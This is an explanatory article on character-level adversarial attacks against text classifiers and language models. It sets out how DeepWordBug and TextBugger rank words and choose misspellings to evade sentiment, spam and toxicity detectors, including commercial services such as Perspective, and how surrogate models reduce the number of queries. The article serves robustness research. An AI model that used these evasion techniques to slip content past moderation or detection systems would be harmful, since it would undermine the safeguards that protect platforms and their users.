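# Character-level text attacks on language models and their use in simulations: DeepWordBug, TextBugger and their successors

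## What a character-level attack on a language model is

A character-level attack is a change to a few letters, spaces or symbols in a text, chosen to make a language model err while people can still read the text. "Language model" here means anything from the small classifiers of the 2010s, which could only sort texts into categories, to the chatbots and software agents of 2026. Spammers were misspelling words to get past e-mail filters long before two research groups automated the technique. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced a program called DeepWordBug, and *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the same name. Both programs find the words that a model's answer depends on and misspell them.

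### A misspelled review

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier correctly labels as positive. Swapping two letters to turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful" changes the label to negative. So does dropping one letter from "downbeat" (giving "dwnbeat") while leaving "beautiful" alone. A person may notice the typo but still reads the review as positive. Pruthi and colleagues changed only the letters between a word's first and last, because psychologists have found that readers cope well with jumbled letters as long as those two stay in place.

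The misspelled review is an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered text that keeps its meaning for people but causes the model to give a wrong answer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies creating such examples as an evasion attack, which changes the input to a trained model without affecting its training.

In symbols, let $F$ be the model, $x$ a text that it labels correctly, and $x'$ the altered text. The attacker wants

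$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{with} \quad d(x, x') \le k,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the texts are and $k$ is the largest change allowed. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $t$ needs $F(x') = t$, which is harder when there are many possible answers. Gao and colleagues adapted this definition from research on images, where a small change means a small shift in the brightness of pixels. Letters have no such scale, so for text they measured $d$ in edits.

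Limiting edits does not guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. Changing one letter turns "not good" into "now good", and a model that changes its answer to match the new meaning is correct. Pruthi and colleagues guarded against this by not editing very common words or words shorter than four letters.

### What the attacker can see

A classifier sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative. Many classifiers return a *confidence score* for each category. The scores add up to 1, and the category with the highest score is the answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a complaint about a Jodie Foster film that Amazon's sentiment service rated 100% negative. After they put a space inside "weak" and look-alike characters into "Unfortunately" and "terrible", the service rated the complaint 89% positive.

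The model's confidence score is much more useful to an attacker than its label. If a misspelling lowers the confidence from 95% to 70%, the label stays the same, but the attacker knows to keep that misspelling and add another. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a misspelling helped until the label changes.

*Black-box access* means that the attacker can send text and see the model's answer, sometimes with a score, but cannot see inside the model. *White-box access* means that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can use them to calculate how strongly each word affects the answer. NIST places a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. Commercial services are normally black boxes, and many of them limit or charge for queries. An attacker can get around the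 limit by preparing the misspellings on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in that accepts any number of queries, and then sending them to the *target model*, the one under attack. This works only if the same misspellings cause errors in both models.

### Tokens and edit distance

A model processes text in units called *tokens*. In the models that Gao and colleagues attacked, a token was either a whole word or a single character. In current language models, a token is usually a word or part of one, so a misspelling can change which tokens the model receives.

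*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, measures a misspelling in letters, as people do. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it recursively. If both texts begin with the same character, their distance is the distance between what remains after that character is removed from each. If they begin with different characters, the distance is 1 plus the smallest distance that results from removing the first character from one text, from the other, or from both. If one text is empty, the distance is the number of characters in the other.

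| Original | Altered | Change | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | Hallo | one substitution | 1 |
| Hello | Helo | one deletion | 1 |
| Hello | Helloo | one insertion | 1 |
| Hello | Haloo | two substitutions | 2 |
| heart | herat | swap of two neighbouring letters | 2 |

The Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two adjacent characters as 2 because it has no swap operation. A limit of 30 therefore permits thirty substitutions but only fifteen swaps, and two attacks under the same limit may have altered quite different numbers of words. A variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap as 1.

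Edit distance also gives a rough idea of how visible an attack is. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) converts it into a similarity score by dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. The film review above has 60 characters, so the swap in "beautiful" gives a similarity of 1 − 2/60, or about 0.97. The score doesn't account for meaning, as "now good" shows, but it is useful for look-alike edits such as "ca||" for "call".

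An attacker has many options even with a single edit. A text of $n$ characters has $2n+1$ places to edit, counting the characters, the gaps between them and the two ends. With an alphabet of $g$ symbols, each place can be filled with any symbol or left empty, which gives at most $g+1$ choices. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the product, $(g+1)(2n+1)$, as an upper bound on the number of texts within one edit. For the 60-character review and the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, the bound is 96 × 121 = 11,616. The bound grows exponentially with the number of edits, so checking every possible misspelling soon becomes impractical and attackers need a more efficient way to search.

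### Measuring the damage

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of a set of reviews correctly, and 60% after someone has misspelled them. The loss is 20 percentage points. The *performance drop rate*, a measure from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, expresses the loss as a fraction of the original score:

$$\text{performance drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}} = 1 - \frac{60}{80} = 0.25.$$

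Zhu and colleagues used a relative measure because they compared models with very different starting scores on tasks with different scoring systems. A model that falls from 40% to 20% drops 20 points but loses half its original score, so its drop rate is 0.5. A negative rate means that the model scored better on the altered text.

The same quantity goes by other names. Gao and colleagues print it as a percentage under the heading "Decrease", and *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls it "relative degradation". Both would report 25% for the example above, which is easy to misread as a drop of 25 points.

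*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the attack achieves its aim. Researchers usually count only cases that the model got right before the attack, because an attack can't cause an error that the model already makes. For example, *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) counts an attack on content moderation as successful when it reverses an initially correct judgement, though its attacks use fake reviewer comments rather than misspellings.

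The two rates can coincide. If a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly and the attack only makes 20 of those 80 labels wrong, the success rate is 20/80, or 25%, which matches the drop rate of 0.25. But a misspelling can also happen to correct a wrong label. If 24 of the 80 correct labels become wrong and 4 of the 20 wrong ones become right, the score is still 60% and the drop rate is still 0.25, but the success rate is 24/80, or 30%. Both rates also depend on how much the attacker may change, and even a 100% success rate shows very little if the attack rewrites half of each text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore report the average edit distance alongside the success rate.

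### Searched attacks and random misspellings

A *searched attack* queries a model to find which edits do the most harm. DeepWordBug and TextBugger both work this way. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that collects such attacks, treats the repeated querying as a separate component called the search method. *Random misspellings* are typing errors inserted by a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters in every tenth word, without querying the model.

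The gap between the two is easy to underestimate. Say that a review has 200 permitted one-letter edits and that exactly one of them flips the label. A search that tries them all succeeds every time. A single random edit fails 199 times out of 200. Pruthi and colleagues put the searched case into a formula. Let $A(s)$ be the set of permitted alterations of a text $s$, let $C$ be the classifier, and let $y$ be the correct label. Robustness is then

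$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbf{1}[C(s') = y]\Big],$$

the share of texts on which the classifier is right for *every* permitted alteration. A test with random misspellings replaces the minimum by an average over $A(s)$. A minimum can never exceed an average, so a model will look at least as robust under random misspellings as under a full search of the same edits. A search that takes shortcuts may miss the harmful edit, and the robustness it measures is then too high.

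A search estimates what a determined opponent could do, while random misspellings estimate what careless typing does, so neither test can replace the other. Some research mixes the two. Zhu and colleagues, for example, run searched attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger, on the instructions given to chatbots and present the results as imitations of users' typos. The altered words may well look like typos, but ordinary users don't try many versions of an instruction and send the one that works worst. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that operate software tools, comes closer to everyday use with a "typo" condition that adds keyboard noise to the user's request.

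*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes two common ways of sorting misspellings, as intentional or unintentional and as natural or synthetic (generated by a program). A spammer who types a zero for an "o" out of habit misspells intentionally, but without searching for a spelling that fools a model. A program that scatters typos at random produces synthetic misspellings even though nobody is trying to fool a model.

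Some tests corrupt messages without misspelling them. Xu and colleagues remove information that an agent needs, add irrelevant information, or replace correct information with false information. One of their edits only inserts a hyphen into the name of a software tool, but its purpose is to make the tool's description wrong. Failures on such tests are weak evidence about how well a model handles misspellings, because a reader can't recover a missing figure the way they can recover "beautiful" from "beuatiful".

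### Edits before and after the model

An *input-side edit* changes text before the model under test reads it. A chatbot's input often has two parts, which Zhu and colleagues call the prompt (the instruction) and the sample (the material to work on). A misspelling in one sample can spoil one answer, but a misspelling in the prompt can spoil every answer the model gives under it. An agent, meaning a language model that uses software tools to take actions in several steps, reads text from more sources. Xu and colleagues list four channels: what the user writes, the procedures the agent must follow, context carried over from earlier steps, and the descriptions and results of its tools.

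An *output-side edit* changes text after a model has written it and before a person, detector, judge or other agent reads it. For example, someone might have a chatbot write a hundred product reviews, then misspell a few words in each to get them past a detector of machine-written text. The misspellings can make the detector misclassify the reviews, but they don't affect the chatbot, which has already written them.

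In a chain of agents, one agent's output is the next one's input, so the same edit can be both output-side and input-side. If one agent writes "cancel the shipment" and a second agent receives "cancle the shipment", the edit is output-side for the first agent and input-side for the second. A description of the edit therefore has to name the model under test. A single agent can be both the writer and the reader, since notes it wrote at an earlier step may come back to it later as context.

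### Two kinds of simulation

In this field, a simulation is a closed test environment in which programs or models act as the attackers, users, tools or other agents. One kind tests a simulated attacker against a copy of a working system. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) trained classifiers to recognise propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news, as a social media platform might, and then tried to evade them by rephrasing texts. Earlier attacks sometimes needed several thousand queries for a single text, and a real platform would block an account long before that. Przybyła and colleagues normally allowed 50, because estimates of how many posts a platform accepts from one user range from 10 to 100 a day. An attacker that misspelled words instead of rephrasing would face the same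 limit.

Limiting the number of attempts makes the simulation more realistic, but the attacker still has a large advantage over a real user. The program can see how far each attempt lowers the classifier's confidence and uses this to choose the next one, while a user whose post has disappeared can't see that score. How well a result carries over to a real platform depends as much on access to the score as on the number of attempts, and also on how closely the copy resembles the original.

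The other kind is a simulated setting in which several language-model agents exchange messages while they work on a task. Researchers alter some of the messages, or add an agent that does so, and record whether the group completes the task and whether an error spreads or another agent catches it. The damage need not come from an attacker, since a faulty channel can also garble a message. The agents can also respond to the damage. In some of the tests by Xu and colleagues, one agent works with a simulated user. The researchers delete a fact that the agent needs, and the user supplies it if the agent asks. Unlike a classifier reading a single film review, an agent that cannot make out a misspelled word could likewise ask the sender what it meant.

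## How DeepWordBug and TextBugger choose and misspell words

When DeepWordBug and TextBugger appeared, most text classifiers read whole words and looked each one up in a fixed list. Both programs rank the words in a text by importance and misspell them in order, starting with the most important. Against those classifiers, which words were misspelled mattered far more than the kind of typo.

### Four ways to score a word

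Let $y$ be the model's label for an unaltered text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, and let $F_y$ be the model's confidence in that label. An attacker with white-box access could differentiate $F_y$ with respect to each token to estimate which one matters most. DeepWordBug needs only black-box access with confidence scores. It alters the text, sends it to the model and records how $F_y$ changes. Gao and colleagues tested four ways of doing this.

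The *Replace-1 score* swaps one token for a placeholder that means "unknown word" and measures how far the confidence falls:

$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F_y(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F_y(x_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, x_n).$$

Using the same placeholder everywhere keeps the scores comparable and spares the attacker a search through all possible replacements.

The *Temporal Head Score* suits recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. It measures how much the confidence rises when a token joins the words before it:

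$$\text{THS}(x_i) = F_y(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, x_i) - F_y(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

This ignores everything that comes later, and a word such as "hardly" has little effect until the next word arrives. The *Temporal Tail Score* therefore looks at the rest of the text, with and without the token at its start:

$$\text{TTS}(x_i) = F_y(x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) - F_y(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n).$$

The *Combined Score* adds the head and tail scores, with a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker chooses:

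$$\text{CS}(x_i) = \text{THS}(x_i) + \lambda\,\text{TTS}(x_i).$$

Gao and colleagues illustrate the scores with the sentence "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". The table below shows the scores for the word "favorite", using invented confidence values for the label "positive".

| Score | With "favorite" | Without "favorite" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | whole sentence: 0.95 | "This is definitely my (unknown) restaurant": 0.75 | 0.20 |
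| Temporal Head | "This is definitely my favorite": 0.80 | "This is definitely my": 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Temporal Tail | "favorite restaurant": 0.85 | "restaurant": 0.55 | 0.30 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the Combined Score is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. DeepWordBug repeats the calculation for the other five words. If "definitely" scored 0.30 and the rest scored lower, the program would misspell "favorite" first and "definitely" second.

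Scoring this sentence by Replace-1 takes seven queries, one for the original and one for each altered version. The number grows in proportion to the text's length, so a 200-word review takes about 200 queries before the first misspelling. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network produces all the head scores in a single pass, because it processes the text in order and so covers every beginning of it. But this helps only an attacker who can see the network's output after each word. An attacker outside a commercial service has to send each beginning separately.

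### Four typos and a budget

DeepWordBug edits the tokens in order of score, highest first. It has four kinds of edit, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with the word "Computer".

| Edit | What it does | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring letters | Comptuer | 2 |
| Substitution | replaces a letter with a random one | Computnr | 1 |
| Deletion | removes a random letter | Compter | 1 |
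| Insertion | adds a random letter | Comnputer | 1 |

The attacker sets a budget, $\epsilon$, for the total edit distance. The program keeps editing until the total reaches $\epsilon$, even if the label changes sooner. With a budget of 30, a text that would have been misclassified after three substitutions still gets all 30, provided it has enough words. This suits a researcher who wants to plot accuracy against the amount of change, but a spammer would stop once the label changed.

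Some classifiers take characters instead of words as input. For these, DeepWordBug uses its ranking to choose single characters to overwrite. In the published examples it replaces them with a space, so "could" becomes "co ld".

### The tests on eight datasets

Gao and colleagues attacked two kinds of classifier that they had trained themselves. The Word-LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The Char-CNN is a convolutional network that slides small pattern detectors along the characters. The eight datasets covered news topics, encyclopedia entries, questions from Yahoo! Answers, Amazon and Yelp reviews (each in a two-class and a five-class version), and e-mails from the energy company Enron mixed with spam.

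The table gives the mean relative loss of accuracy (the performance drop rate, as a percentage) at a budget of 30.

| How the program chose what to edit | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By gradient (white-box) | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Temporal Head Score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Combined Score | 64.4% | 30.4% |
| Temporal Tail Score | 68.1% | 31.8% |

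The paper's headline figures, 68% for the Word-LSTM and 48% for the Char-CNN, use the best scoring method for each model. An attacker who can't see inside the model wouldn't know beforehand which method to use. Replace-1 was the safest choice because it did well against both models. The Temporal Head Score did no better against the Char-CNN than picking characters at random.

One of the figures averaged in the gradient row is wrong. On AG's News, a set of short news items, the gradient method cut the Word-LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%, but Gao and colleagues list it as 10%. Correcting this raises the mean from 16.5% to about 21%, still far below the black-box scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance.

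Thirty one-letter typos alter about 16% of the words in an average Enron e-mail, which has 190 words, but nearly three-quarters of those in an average news item, which has only 41. Yet thirty random typos lowered the Word-LSTM's accuracy on the news items by only 1.3%, which is odd, because a random choice of thirty words out of 41 would hit most of the important ones too. The comparison between random and targeted typos is easier to trust on the Yelp reviews, which average 130 words. In the two-class version, random typos lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 95.4%, while typos chosen by the Temporal Tail Score lowered it to 34.5%.

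The published examples also vary widely in readability. In one spam message about refinancing, the only new errors are "nwes" and "thuosands", and they cut the model's spam score from 1.00 to 0.14. In a legitimate e-mail about gas pipelines, fourteen of the 23 words are misspelled, and a phrase like "tp hte caethage curve" takes some effort to read. Gao and colleagues believed that most readers would understand such texts, but left readers to judge for themselves. They also report that the classifiers already misclassified many texts at a budget of 5, which is better evidence of a practical attack than the results at 30.

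Misspellings that DeepWordBug made for one model also worked on others. Gao and colleagues trained four versions of the LSTM, which read in one direction or both and started from different representations of words, and tested each on texts altered to fool another. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The four models were similar, so this was an easy test of transfer.

### Why one wrong letter erased a word

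A word-level model of that period had a dictionary and a learned *word vector* for each word in it, a list of numbers that represents how people use the word. Every word missing from the dictionary received the same "unknown" vector. The word "favorite" was a strong sign of a happy customer, but misspelling it as "favorlte" replaced its vector with the "unknown" one, even though a human reader still saw "favorite".

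This explains why the kind of typo hardly mattered when Gao and colleagues compared the four edits on the Word-LSTM. Each did nearly the same damage, apart from swaps, which use up the allowed edits twice as fast. A dictionary of 20,000 words gave no more protection than one of 5,000. This also helps explain why attacks transfer between word-level models, since a misspelling that is missing from one dictionary is probably missing from the next.

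A typo can accidentally produce another real word, and one-letter changes to short English words often do, as when "film" becomes "firm". Gao and colleagues thought this unlikely because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary rarely holds more than 50,000 words, but their calculation describes random strings rather than small changes to real words.

In the Enron data, 70% of the occurrences of the "unknown" vector were in spam, so the classifier had learned to associate unfamiliar words with spam. Misspelling words therefore worked better for making legitimate e-mail look like spam than for the spammer's goal of getting spam through the filter. This association probably also explains why even random typos reduced the Word-LSTM's accuracy by 30% on this dataset, far more than on any other. About 90% of the model's wrong answers on the Enron data had a confidence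 above 0.9, so a rule that rejected low-confidence answers would have caught few of them.

The Char-CNN lost almost half its accuracy, even though it had no dictionary of words and its designers had hoped that reading characters would make it less sensitive to misspellings. Gao and colleagues concluded that the networks of the time, whatever their input, did not learn that words with similar spellings are likely to be the same word. The language models of 2026 break an unfamiliar word into fragments, so a misspelling changes their input without replacing the whole word with an "unknown" token.

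### TextBugger's search: sentences first, then words

Li and colleagues designed TextBugger for attacks on commercial services, where every query takes time or costs money. TextBugger has a white-box version and a black-box version, which differ only in how they rank words.

With white-box access, TextBugger ranks each word by the derivative of the model's confidence with respect to that word:

$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

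With black-box access it ranks sentences before words. It splits the document into sentences $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and sends each one to the model on its own. It discards every sentence that the model labels differently from the whole document, and sorts the others by the model's confidence, $F_y(s_i)$. Then it takes the highest-ranked sentence and scores each of its words by deletion:

$$C_{w_j} = F_y(w_1, \dots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \dots, w_m).$$

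TextBugger's deletion score resembles DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score but needs no placeholder, which helps when the attacker doesn't know how the service represents unknown words. TextBugger misspells the words of a sentence in order of importance and moves to the next sentence only if the label hasn't changed.

Suppose a negative review has ten sentences of 15 words each, and two misspellings in the most negative sentence are enough to change the review's label. Ranking all 150 words takes 150 queries. TextBugger then tests five versions of each of the two words it misspells, which brings the total to 160. If it ranks the sentences first, it needs ten queries for the sentences, 15 for the words in the top sentence and ten for the misspellings, for a total of 35. If the attack had to work through all ten sentences, ranking them first would add only ten queries compared with ranking every word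 at the start.

The shortcut relies on the opinion being concentrated in a few sentences, as it usually is in a review. It can also discard useful words. A classifier might label "What a wonderful way to waste an evening" as positive on its own, even though "waste" contributes to the negative label for the whole review. TextBugger would then drop the sentence and never try misspelling "waste".

### Five candidate edits, one of them a whole word

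DeepWordBug makes a random typo in each chosen word without comparing alternatives. TextBugger creates five altered versions of each chosen word, which Li and colleagues call "bugs". It sends the text to the model with each bug and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most.

| Edit | What it does | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | puts a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | removes a letter other than the first or last | folish |
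| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring inner letters | fooilsh |
| Sub-C | replaces a letter with a look-alike symbol or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Sub-W | replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours | silly |

Li and colleagues say they insert spaces only into words shorter than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real words. However, their examples include "f oolish" and "awfull y", which are both seven-letter words.

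The last edit, Sub-W, replaces the whole word, so TextBugger is not a purely character-level attack, and the success rates that Li and colleagues report for it don't measure character edits alone. The "nearest neighbours" are words with similar vectors in GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. Similar vectors don't guarantee similar meanings. "Worst" and "better", for example, appear in much the same contexts, and Li and colleagues found that some collections put them close together. They chose GloVe to avoid such pairs. In the published examples, Sub-W also changed "no" to "No", which affected a model's answer, probably because the model stored the two forms as separate words.

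Sub-W was among the least used edits, so most edits changed letters or spaces. Inserting a space was the most common edit against Microsoft's and Amazon's services, while substituting look-alike characters was the most common against IBM's service and Facebook's fastText. This variation suggests that the systems handled spaces, symbols and spelling differently. If they had all simply mapped misspellings to one "unknown" vector, the kind of typo should have made little difference.

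After each replacement, TextBugger checks whether the text still resembles the original. A separate model, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns both texts into vectors $p$ and $q$, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(p, q) = \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert\,\lVert q \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity falls to 0.8 or below, the attack fails and stops. If it stays above 0.8, the attack succeeds and stops if the label has changed; otherwise, TextBugger goes on to the next word. TextBugger therefore limits the estimated change in meaning instead of setting a maximum number of edits, as DeepWordBug does.

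### The tests on commercial systems

Li and colleagues first ran the white-box version against three classifiers they had trained on film reviews. It succeeded on 80% to 95% of the reviews while changing 4% to 10% of the words. Random misspellings in 10% of the words succeeded on fewer than 3% of the reviews, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding on random choice.

The black-box version was tested on ten sentiment systems, nine online services and one model released by Facebook. The table gives attack success rates on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that average 216 words.

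| System | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| TextProcessing | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| TheySay | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| ParallelDots | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| Aylien | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| Facebook fastText | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
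| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Mashape | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

Against Amazon's service, TextBugger changed 1.2% of the words, or two or three per review. It was about five to fifteen times faster than DeepWordBug. An average attack on Google's service took TextBugger 33 seconds and DeepWordBug 267.

Li and colleagues had DeepWordBug change 10% of the words in every text, or about 22 words in an average IMDB review. TextBugger could stop after two words or go past 10% if a text needed more changes. The fixed quota meant that DeepWordBug kept changing words in easy reviews, where a few typos might have been enough, and had to stop at 10% in hard ones. Still, DeepWordBug succeeded less often on all ten systems even though it changed more words on average, so the quota probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues say DeepWordBug had to change more words partly because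 it picks an edit at random, while TextBugger tests the candidates and keeps the best. The comparison can't isolate the effect of testing candidates, because TextBugger could also use look-alike characters, insert spaces and replace whole words.

On a second set of reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes and averaging 32 words, the gap between the two attacks was narrower for most systems. Against Amazon, TextBugger succeeded on 95.7% of these reviews and DeepWordBug on 69.1%. Against Google, the rates were 86.9% and 67.3%.

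Detectors of abusive comments proved harder to fool. Li and colleagues attacked five systems using Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. They had to train two of the systems, IBM's classifier and fastText, themselves on the same comments. TextBugger succeeded on 58% to 82% of the texts, and DeepWordBug on 9% to 79%. Against Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, TextBugger succeeded on 60.1% and DeepWordBug on 33.5%. Some of these successes required heavy editing. TextBugger changed 32% of the words to reach 68.4% against Aylien's detector, so the 

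edited texts may no longer count as the same comments.

All these attacks queried the target directly and saw its confidence scores. Li and colleagues also tried the surrogate approach, preparing texts on their own classifiers and then sending them unchanged to the public systems. Without queries to the target, success fell from near certainty to between 14.5% and 39.5% for sentiment, and between 23.1% and 54.3% for toxicity. Those rates may still be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand posts. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions, so the figures describe the services as they stood in 2018. In the researchers' own tests, spell checking and retraining each weakened the attack but did not stop it.

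### Whether people could still read the texts

Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them unaltered texts and texts that TextBugger had altered and used to fool a classifier. The workers judged whether each review was positive or negative, or whether each comment was toxic. They gave the original label to 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. In both groups, most of the mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts.

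The workers also marked anything that looked like an error. They found 30% of TextBugger's edits and 38% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice and replaced words the hardest. An ordinary visitor to a review site, who isn't looking for errors, would presumably notice fewer of the edits.

Participants in the study made a single judgement about each text. A reader can tell that a review is negative even when several words are unreadable, so the 94.9% does not show that readers could still understand every detail. The figure also does not apply to DeepWordBug, whose thirty typos in a short news item alter the text much more than the handful that TextBugger typically made.

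### The versions that later studies run

Most later studies that report results for "DeepWordBug" or "TextBugger" ran the versions in TextAttack rather than the original 2018 programs. TextAttack is a software library by Morris and colleagues, several of whom worked at the University of Virginia, where DeepWordBug originated. The QData account, which hosts the original DeepWordBug code, now directs visitors to TextAttack. Its maintainers still update the library, and its package page lists version 0.3.11, from August 2026.

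The library builds every attack from four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, constraints rule out unacceptable edits, a transformation produces the edits, and a search method selects which to try. A ready-made combination of these parts is called a recipe. The recipes for DeepWordBug and TextBugger keep the main ideas of the papers but change many details.

| Setting | Original paper | Current TextAttack recipe |
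|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug: ranking | four alternative scores | placeholder replacement only |
| DeepWordBug: edits | one kind per run, applied at random | one random edit of each kind, best one kept |
| DeepWordBug: end of search | when it has spent the budget | when the label changes or no options remain |
| TextBugger: ranking | sentences, then words | words only |
| TextBugger: substituted characters | look-alikes and neighbouring keys | look-alikes only |
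| TextBugger: replacement words | GloVe vectors | "counter-fitted" vectors |
| Both: very common words | open to editing | excluded |

The DeepWordBug recipe in TextAttack keeps the limit of 30 on edit distance, but most texts receive far fewer than 30 edits because the search ends as soon as it reaches its goal. The recipe also leaves words such as "the" unchanged, while the original program would turn "the" into "hte". It ranks words by a version of Replace-1, and TextAttack's ranking code offers no head, tail or combined score. The placeholder is the bracketed name that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, uses for unknown words. If a model's vocabulary lacks this entry, the model receives the placeholder as an odd string, and the ranking measures the effect of that string.

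TextAttack's version of TextBugger omits the sentence step, so it loses the query savings that Li and colleagues had designed. It may also test more versions of each word than the original did, because by default its look-alike edit produces a variant for every letter it can replace, and it considers up to five replacement words. Those words come from counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. The replacement keeps the original word's capitalisation, so the attack cannot change "no" to "No". By default TextAttack measures similarity by the angle between two vectors, whereas Li and colleagues used the cosine of that angle, but the difference is slight here. If similarity is defined in the usual way, as 1 minus the angle divided by 180°, then 0.8 corresponds to 36°, and the cosine of 36° is about 0.81.

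The recipes have also changed. In 2020, the TextBugger recipe ranked words by the placeholder method, but it now ranks them by deletion, as the paper does. Two studies that name the same attack and library may therefore have misspelled different words.

The version of DeepWordBug in OpenAttack, a second library, differs even more. By default it replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, and it changes at most five words, with no limit on edit distance. It offers all four scores but always sorts words from the lowest score to the highest. This is correct for Replace-1, where the score is the confidence that remains after the replacement, so the most important word has the lowest score. For the other three, the score is the size of the change in confidence, so the attack starts with the least important words.

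Morris and colleagues advise against comparing recipes with their default constraints, because a recipe with looser constraints can succeed more often even if its search method is no better. This problem applies to DeepWordBug and TextBugger. DeepWordBug limits edit distance, while TextBugger limits a computed similarity, and no setting makes the two limits equivalent.

Morris and colleagues also reran DeepWordBug with the library. Against an LSTM on AG's News, it succeeded on 83.4% of the texts and changed 19% of the words. They list the original result as 72.5%, but that seems to be the relative loss of accuracy, which Gao and colleagues had reported as 72.6%, rather than a success rate. The apparent improvement is therefore hard to interpret.

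The runs against BERT are more informative because BERT splits an unlisted word into fragments, so it need not treat an ordinary misspelling as "unknown". DeepWordBug succeeded less often against BERT than against the LSTM on all four datasets that Morris and colleagues used for both models. The gap was about one percentage point on one set of film reviews and 23 points on AG's News. Still, DeepWordBug succeeded against BERT on 60.7% of the AG's News texts, and 99.0% of the time on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Misspellings found by search could evidently cause many errors even when the model did not treat the misspelled word as unknown.

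## What random misspellings do to models that read word fragments

Today's chatbots have vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, including whole words, fragments of words and single characters or bytes. They can therefore take in any string without mapping unfamiliar words to a single "unknown" vector. Many developers build the vocabulary with *byte-pair encoding*, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large collection of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in several pieces.

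A typo undoes those joins. The split below is an invented example, since each vocabulary divides words in its own way.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| favorite | favorite |
| favorlte | fav + or + l + te |

For the misspelling, the model receives four tokens that keep seven of the eight letters in place. None has much to do with liking something, and one is normally the word "or". The model has to infer the intended word from these tokens and the rest of the sentence.

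### Rebuilding a word from its letters

Models can do a good deal of this rebuilding when the letters are correct. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models from 2024 correctly spelled questions one letter at a time. On four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3 to 9.1. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three, lost 31 to 36. (The number before the "B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters.)

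To see how the models coped, Yang and colleagues compared the internal state that each layer computes for each letter with the model's vectors for whole tokens. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches for any letter in the text. At their best layers, Gemma recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama 56% to 71% and Qwen 51% to 55%. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy, so the recovery rate is a poor guide to which model copes better.

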